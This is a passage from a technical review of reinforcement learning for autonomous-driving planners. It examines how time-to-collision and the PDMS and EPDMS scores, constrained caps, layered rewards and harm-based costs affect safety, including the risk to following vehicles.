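Reinforcement learning improved Qwen-Drive and both sizes of ReCogDrive when they were tested with the controller, but seriously harmed them under playback, where the TTC term fell along with the total score. NoRD and TOAD improved in both settings.

Qwen-Drive's plans may help explain what went wrong. In an earlier playback test, 83% of its plans after training called for slowing down between the first and second half-second. But each new plan tended to raise the speed where the previous one had called for slowing, by 2.2 m/s on average. In one scene the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. The upward revisions were much smaller with the controller. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may suppress variations in the plans that cause problems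 under playback, but they have not isolated the cause.

Real cars cannot follow a plan perfectly, so playback is the less realistic test in that respect. The scenes were also unusually hard, which probably makes the losses larger than they would be in ordinary traffic. Even so, a safety gain that depends on one controller may disappear when a manufacturer uses a different one.

A small road test gave a more favourable result. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of ReCogDrive-2B on an electric van, with a safety driver who did not know which version was driving. The route had a left-hand bend, which neither version completed. In all six paired drives, the reinforcement-trained version got further before the safety driver intervened, by an average of 10.4 metres. The test measured distance, so it provides little evidence about near misses or other road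 users.

### The TTC term before and after training

For the ordinary navtest scenes, Huang and colleagues give the separate terms for ReCogDrive-2B. They scored both versions on 12,118 scenes.

| Term | Before | After | Scenes penalised only before | Scenes penalised only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.941 | 0.951 | 337 | 216 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.980 | 0.981 | 101 | 88 |
| Staying on the road | 0.946 | 0.976 | 440 | 72 |
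| Progress | 0.804 | 0.858 | – | – |

Training raised both TTC and progress here. It removed 337 TTC failures and introduced 216 new ones, a net improvement in 1% of scenes. At-fault collisions differed by only 13 scenes, which could easily be chance. Most of the PDMS gain came from staying on the road. For the larger model, Li and colleagues report a similar pattern, with TTC rising from 94.3 to 95.2 out of 100 and progress from 81.1 to 83.5.

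Training can have little effect on TTC even when the reward weights it heavily. Zhu and colleagues also examined Plan-R1, a policy trained for nuPlan with a reward that weights TTC five times as heavily as progress. Under that reward, a progress gain of 0.05 offsets TTC failures in only 1% more scenes. After reinforcement learning, Plan-R1's TTC term went from 0.901 to 0.902 in replayed traffic and from 0.888 to 0.902 in reactive traffic, and neither change was statistically clear. Its overall score rose clearly in both. TTC probably changed little because a pass-or-fail term gives the policy a learning signal only when some of its sampled plans pass and others fail. That may not happen often if about nine in ten scenes already pass.

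Gains on the training scenes may also fail to carry over to new ones. Huang and colleagues had a DiffusionDrive policy generate 20 plans for each of 20,000 frames from three cities, then trained it to copy the plan with the highest true PDMS for each frame. The copied plans averaged 0.965, compared with 0.887 for the policy's own first choices. But in Boston, which was not in the training data, the retrained policy scored 0.008 to 0.108 lower than before, depending on the learning rate. Although the policy was trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, the result shows that training with an accurate score does not guarantee improvement elsewhere.

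All these figures describe the ego vehicle's own record. Zhu and colleagues count at-fault collisions, which can hurt other people, but they do not measure the TTC of the vehicle behind, how hard its driver has to brake, or the rear-end crashes that the filter excludes. A policy that shifted risk to the vehicles behind it could therefore produce the same results as one that didn't.

### What the extended score changes

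The second version of NAVSIM uses the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 C + 2 EC) / 16

DDC is compliance with the driving direction, TL is compliance with traffic lights, and LK is lane keeping. EC, extended comfort, checks whether successive plans lead to consistent motion. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, lists the same weights.

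The new score also gives a policy full marks on a term if the human driver in the recording violated it too, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains. This avoids penalising a policy for crossing a line to pass a parked van, but it also excuses violations much worse than the human's. The rule makes no difference to TTC on navtest, because the human drivers there always pass that term.

EPDMS adds a second stage that tests the policy from artificial starting positions near the end of its first plan, so the policy has to handle situations the human driver never reached.

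These changes expose several of the problems that PDMS missed. When Zhu and colleagues rescored ReCogDrive-2B's existing navtest plans with EPDMS, its gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 0.042 to 0.019. In the full two-stage test on difficult scenes, its score showed no clear change (0.278 to 0.270), while NoRD's rose from 0.178 to 0.257. ReCogDrive-2B's extended comfort fell from 0.764 to 0.329 in the first stage, so the new term does detect inconsistent replanning. However, neither policy was trained on EPDMS, and one that was might exploit other gaps.

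Progress and TTC still trade off at the same rate in EPDMS, because both still have a weight of 5. A progress gain of 0.05 still offsets TTC failures in 5% more scenes, although each failure now lowers the score by 0.31 points instead of 0.42. TTC is still pass or fail, and the collision term still counts only at-fault collisions. None of the added terms covers the vehicle behind, so EPDMS would stay the same even if that vehicle's driver had to brake hard to avoid the ego vehicle.

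## Which reward designs and tests reduce these side effects?

Designers have tried to fix surrogate rewards by capping total exposure to danger, by using a layered reward that credits progress only once safety checks pass, and by replacing TTC with an estimate of harm to everyone involved. Caps have had mixed results. The layered reward preserved the TTC score where training on PDMS lowered it, but only after an extra stage of training. Including harm to other people in the reward lowered their estimated risk, though including only harm to the ego vehicle achieved most of the same reduction. None of these studies measured how hard the driver behind had to brake, which requires a separate test.

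### A cap instead of a weight

With an ordinary TTC penalty, the designer picks a weight and finds out after training how much low TTC remains. With a constraint, the designer picks the acceptable amount, say one second below the TTC threshold per drive, and training finds the weight. As in COX-Q, training keeps the low-TTC seconds apart from the reward, as a cost with a limit. The weight λ on this cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of drives, training adjusts the price:

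new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − limit))

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, use an update of this kind with a step size of 0.001. (They are a different group from the Hu teams behind the merging and motorway studies.)

The table shows a made-up run with a limit of 1 second and a step size of 0.5. At λ = 0, the policy spends 4 seconds per drive at low TTC, and each increase of 1 in λ cuts that time by 1 second.

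| Round | λ | Low TTC per drive | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 s | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 s | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.75 s | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 1.38 s | 2.81 |
| Eventually | 3 | 1 s | 3 |

If denser traffic raised the exposure at λ = 0 to 6 seconds, a fixed weight of 3 would leave 3 seconds per drive. The update would raise λ to 5 and bring exposure back to the limit. A cap therefore removes much of the trial and error in setting weights. It still limits the same measure of exposure, so tailgating at equal speed incurs no penalty at any λ. Unlike potential-based shaping, a cap also changes which policy is best, by design.

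*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a constrained policy among its baselines. (This is not the Yan team that compared safety metrics on simulated crashes.) The team trained the constrained policy and a plain policy in CARLA, then counted drives without a collision. In the forced cut-in scenes, nearby cars may suddenly change lanes when the ego vehicle comes close.

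| Scene | Plain policy | Constrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway | 8.6% | 96.9% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% |
| Two-lane motorway, forced cut-ins | 5.0% | 37.9% |
| Merging, forced cut-ins | 62.0% | 48.7% |
| Exiting, forced cut-ins | 27.5% | 64.2% |

The constrained policy did better in three of the six scenes and worse in the other three, but it crashed less often during training in all six. Yan and colleagues do not say which cost the baseline caps, so the comparison is about constrained training in general, not TTC.

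Hu and colleagues found a smaller but steadier benefit with a cost of 1 for each collision or red light violation. On a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway, the collision rate in tests was 24% for an ordinary policy and 17% for the same algorithm with a constraint. Both rates had a spread of about 12 percentage points, so the gain is uncertain. They attribute the violations that remain under constrained methods mainly to sparse costs, which provide less signal as violations become rare. A TTC cost would give a denser signal, but in the COX-Q experiments, surrogate costs sped up early learning and worsened the final policy.

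### Where an average cap leaves the danger

A limit of one second at low TTC per drive applies to the average across drives. Over 100 drives, a policy meets it if it has one second at low TTC in every drive, or ten seconds in each of ten drives and none in the rest.

Training can lead to the uneven pattern because λ sets the same penalty for a second of low TTC everywhere. Suppose λ is 3 points per second. On an open motorway, avoiding a second of low TTC loses 1 point of progress reward, so the policy slows down. At a busy junction, avoiding the same second by waiting for a larger gap loses 10 points, so the policy accepts the penalty and enters. Violations therefore concentrate where caution loses the most progress, which is often where traffic is densest. This follows from the formula, but the highway results do not show how violations were distributed.

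Many constrained methods discount the cost like the reward, which weakens the constraint on later violations. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a violation ten seconds into a drive counts 37% as much as one at the start. Yan and colleagues also warn that constraints on expected cost can permit violations early in training, or when traffic differs from the training traffic.

A designer could set separate caps for junctions, merges and open road, so that safe driving on motorways could not offset dangerous driving at junctions. Yan and colleagues go further and check every action before the car carries it out. Their filter computes safe distances to the vehicles ahead and behind, both in the car's own lane and in the next lane, and uses them to decide which actions to block. If the gap ahead is safe but the gap behind is not, the car may not slow down, which directly prevents needless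 braking in front of a close follower.

But if the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and the next lane is not clear, the filter only lets the car hold its speed. A tailgater can then keep the car from braking even when the leader is already too close, which is what defenders of the "follower's fault" argument fear.

With the filter, the policy had no collisions in the three ordinary scenes and completed 93% to 95% of drives without a collision when other cars cut in. The reward also depends on safe distance, since speed increases it only while the car keeps that distance. In the two-lane scene with cut-ins, removing this reward structure lowered the share of collision-free drives from 92.9% to 87.1%, while removing the layers of networks that apply the filter lowered it to 38.8%. Most of the safety in that scene therefore came from checking actions rather than from the reward.

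### Safety checks first, progress second

PDMS lets progress offset TTC failures and gives no credit for a TTC above one second. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, address both faults with a reward in layers:

reward = 2F + (1 − F/2) × S + F × P/4

F is 1 if a plan has no at-fault collision, stays on the road and passes the TTC test, and 0 otherwise. P is the progress score. S is a safety grade between 0 and 1 that combines obstacle clearance, TTC and distance from the road edge. S is higher when the smallest margin during the plan is larger and when the first violation comes later.

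A plan that fails a check receives S, which is at most 1. A plan that passes receives between 2 and 2.75, so it always scores higher than a failing one. Failing plans score better when the violation is late and slight than when it is early and severe. A wider margin can increase a passing plan's reward, so the policy can still learn in scenes where all its plans pass.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, use a milder version. They keep PDMS and add a bonus for plans that pass the collision, road, TTC and comfort checks:

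reward = PDMS + λ × P × (2 − P)

Here λ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. The bonus flattens as progress approaches 1, so the last few metres add little. At λ = 1 and a progress of 0.80, the bonus is 0.96. A plan that fails any check gets no bonus.

These gates change how much extra risk a gain in progress can offset. Suppose a plan raises progress from 0.80 to 0.85 but may fail the TTC test. Under PDMS, the gain offsets an extra 5% chance of failure. With the *CARE-Drive* bonus it offsets 2.7%, and under the layered reward at most about 1%, if the safety grade of a passing plan stays the same. The layered reward ranks finished plans strictly, but a policy that cannot foresee the outcome still trades progress against risk, though it accepts much less risk for the same gain.

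Sun and colleagues tested their reward on NAVSIM, with a correction stage before reinforcement learning. In this stage, they collected plans in which the policy crashed or left the road, searched a bank of human trajectories for a similar path that would have been safe in the same scene, and trained the policy to produce a diagnosis and the corrected path. The table gives the scores, out of 100, with and without this stage.

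| Training | No at-fault collision | TTC | Staying on the road | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.6 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Correction stage | 98.7 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Correction, then PDMS reward | 98.2 | 94.9 | 97.8 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Correction, then layered reward | 98.7 | 95.9 | 98.2 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
| Layered reward without correction | 97.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 | 88.8 | 91.2 |

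Training on PDMS raised the progress score by 5.2 points and lowered the TTC score by 1 point. The same kind of training raised both scores in ReCogDrive, so the direction of the TTC change depends on the policy. The layered reward raised progress by as much as PDMS did and left TTC unchanged.

In the last row, the layered reward without the correction stage lowered the TTC score from 95.4 to 94.1 and increased at-fault collisions, even though it ranks every safe plan above every unsafe one. Once most plans in training are safe, the reward for progress may favour faster plans that are unsafe in unfamiliar scenes, but Sun and colleagues do not test this explanation.

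The layered reward includes every term in that table except the total, so the gains show that training improved the measures it optimized. Sun and colleagues also report some measures that the reward omits. In lane keeping and driving direction, their policy scored below five of the six planners they compared it with. They don't report these scores from before reinforcement learning, so the policy may already have scored low then. The safety checks also use the at-fault filter and TTC rule from PDMS, which exclude vehicles approaching from behind.

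The *CARE-Drive* bonus raised PDMS by at most 0.10 points. Ma and colleagues continued training one policy with different values of λ and got a PDMS of 88.74 at λ = 0, 88.75 at 0.5, 88.84 at 1 and 88.72 at 2. Their confidence intervals for other comparisons between their systems extend about 0.2 to 0.4 points either side, so this gain could be chance. They also judge the bonus by PDMS, which is part of the reward, and do not report TTC and collisions separately for this comparison.

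In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues subtracted an extra penalty for collisions and road exits. When they applied it in training the part of the policy that sets the car's heading, scenes with a collision penalty fell from 204 to 201, but scenes with a road exit rose from 497 to 522. Penalizing failures more heavily does not help much if the policy has not learned to avoid them, which may be why the correction stage mattered so much in *RefineDrive*.

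### Estimating harm to everyone

TTC gives the same value for a car about to hit a lorry and a car about to hit a child. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, replace it with an estimate of expected harm:

risk to a person = probability of collision × harm to that person

A prediction model supplies the likely positions of other vehicles, and the probability depends on how close the ego vehicle's planned path comes to them. Harm rises with the change in speed that each party suffers in the impact:

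speed change of A = (mass of B / combined mass) × relative speed

If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. A penalty that counts only harm to the ego vehicle is therefore close to zero for this collision.

Li and Okhrin trained policies with a cap on one of two risk measures. The ego-only measure averages the risk to the ego vehicle. The all-party measure combines the average risk to everyone, the differences between people's risks, and the worst possible harm. The reward already subtracted 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The table gives average risks on 75 recorded scenes held out from training. Ranges cover three settings of the cap.

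| Training | Risk to ego vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Ego-only cost, capped | 0.025–0.044 | 0.099–0.157 |
| All-party cost, capped | 0.029–0.031 | 0.071–0.099 |
| All-party cost, capped, without extra replay | 0.039–0.049 | 0.134–0.165 |
| All-party cost as an ordinary penalty | 0.045 | 0.158 |

The ego-only cost lowered the risk to others by 61% to 75%, so it did not shift risk to them overall. This is because the formula gives both parties to a collision the same probability, and a policy that avoids being hit also avoids hitting others. Front-only TTC terms could still shift risk, because they do not cover collisions from every direction as the ego-only cost does.

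The all-party cost lowered the risk to others further at each cap setting, but the spread between scenes was about as large as the averages. Because this cost also trains the policy to reduce that risk, measuring the risk is a fairer test of the ego-only policies than of the all-party ones.

The cap and the fixed weight in the last two rows gave nearly the same results. The cap did clearly better only when training also replayed more often the moments where the policy's value estimates were most wrong. Risky moments were rare in the recordings, so the policy had few to learn from when training used the cap alone.

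The term for differences between people can lower the cost when one person's risk rises and nobody's falls. Suppose the ego vehicle's risk is 0.02 and a cyclist's is 0.10. The average is 0.06 and the difference is 0.08, so with equal weights the cost is 0.14. If the ego vehicle's risk rises to 0.06 and the cyclist's stays the same, the average rises to 0.08 but the difference falls to 0.04, and the cost falls to 0.12. The calculation also covers only collisions with the ego vehicle, so it leaves out a crash in which another driver swerves to avoid the ego vehicle and hits a third vehicle.

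The risk estimate of Hu and colleagues is narrower. Their learned model predicts how surrounding vehicles will respond to the ego vehicle, and combines the predicted cost with the model's uncertainty:

risk = 0.9 × predicted cost + 0.1 × uncertainty

The full system uses the same cost as the constrained baseline, which counts a minor bump and a pedestrian's death as 1 each and gives no separate weight to other people's injuries. On the long route, the full system collided in 5% of test drives, compared with 17% for the constrained baseline. The risk term accounts for only part of that improvement, because the system also looks several steps ahead, widens its safety margins when uncertain and replaces actions it predicts to be risky. The cap is loose, since a limit of 0.5, taken literally, allows an average predicted violation probability of up to 56% when the model is certain.

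### Measures that the reward leaves out

Li and Okhrin used TTC only to test their policies. They counted moments when TTC was below 2 seconds and the estimated risk to someone else was above 0.25. The policy without a risk cost had the most such moments, and the policy with the all-party cost had three.

One of their scenes shows why a single extra measure is not enough. The ego vehicle follows a cyclist on a narrow road with dense oncoming traffic. The policy without a risk cost starts at a TTC of 3.2 seconds and steers sideways, which makes TTC infinite. The maneuver therefore counts as an improvement by TTC, even though the vehicle then overtakes with an uncomfortably small gap to the cyclist.

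The best additional measures for testing a policy rest on different assumptions from the measure in its reward. For a policy trained on TTC, the safe-distance margin would reveal tailgating, and sideways clearance would reveal close passes. Tests should also count collisions, whatever the reward contains.

### TTC from the car behind

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides a formula for the follower's TTC. The benchmark grades simulated traffic rather than driving policies, but the calculation works for both. It applies when the ego vehicle is ahead of a faster vehicle, in roughly the same path and facing a similar direction. The follower's TTC is then its gap to the ego vehicle divided by its closing speed. A vehicle counts as risky if this value ever drops below 0.5 seconds. That threshold is too low for judging the burden on a human driver. In the lorry example, hard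 braking leaves the follower with a TTC of 2 seconds when its driver reacts, and the value would fall to 0.5 seconds only if the driver did nothing for three seconds. A test of driving policies needs a higher threshold and should also record how hard the follower brakes, because a driver who brakes early at 4 m/s² may keep an acceptable TTC and still have had to make an emergency manoeuvre.

Collision metrics also differ in how they treat fault. Zhang and colleagues count collisions in which the surrounding vehicle is to blame, including when it hits the ego vehicle from behind, whereas PDMS discards those collisions. For a driving policy, it is safer to count every collision and report fault separately, so that a rise in rear-end crashes stays visible.

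A collision count makes sense only if the other vehicles can respond to the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues assembled 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle departs from its recorded path and a sensible driver could still avoid a crash. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion, 83% of the scenes had a collision with the ego vehicle. Under replay, an unfiltered collision count would mostly measure how far a policy strays from the recording.

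Learned traffic models respond, but imperfectly. The table gives averages per scene for replay and three of these models. The last column is the share of time steps in which vehicles accelerate or brake at more than 6 m/s².

| Traffic | At-fault collisions with ego vehicle | Vehicles with TTC below 0.5 s | Implausible acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.98 | 1.54 | 0.2% |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.95 | 10.9% |
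| SMART | 0.14 | 0.40 | 9.7% |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.01% |

These errors can make the ego vehicle appear more or less dangerous than it is. In one merging scene, the ego vehicle enters the main road earlier than in the recording. The car behind brakes in time under one traffic model but hits the ego vehicle under two others, although the ego vehicle drives identically in all three. A model whose cars brake implausibly hard could hide a dangerous cut-in. Comparing two policies in the same traffic, then repeating the comparison with a second traffic model, would reduce both problems.

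A model that imitates recordings well does not necessarily react well. SMART averaged 0.01 collisions per scene when it also controlled the ego vehicle, because it could then coordinate all the vehicles' movements. With an independent ego vehicle, the average was about eleven times as high. Zhang and colleagues also found that most models reacted better when they updated their plans more often.

### Which tests trained policies have faced

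Researchers have run parts of this test programme on policies trained with surrogate terms. They have evaluated ReCogDrive and *RefineDrive* on measures that were not in the policies' rewards. They have also run tests that include the vehicle behind on the car-following policy of Shi and colleagues and the emergency-braking policies in *How to Brake?*, and have tested Plan-R1 and the filtered policy of Yan and colleagues in reactive traffic.

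None of these experiments combines reactive traffic with separate figures for the follower's TTC and braking. *CARE-Drive* and *RefineDrive* report results only on NAVSIM, in replayed traffic. Li and Okhrin's study is the only one here that trains matching ego-only and all-party versions of its capped risk policies and reports the risk to others for each, but its cost function includes no TTC or headway. The same design would suit a comparison of front-only and two-sided TTC terms.
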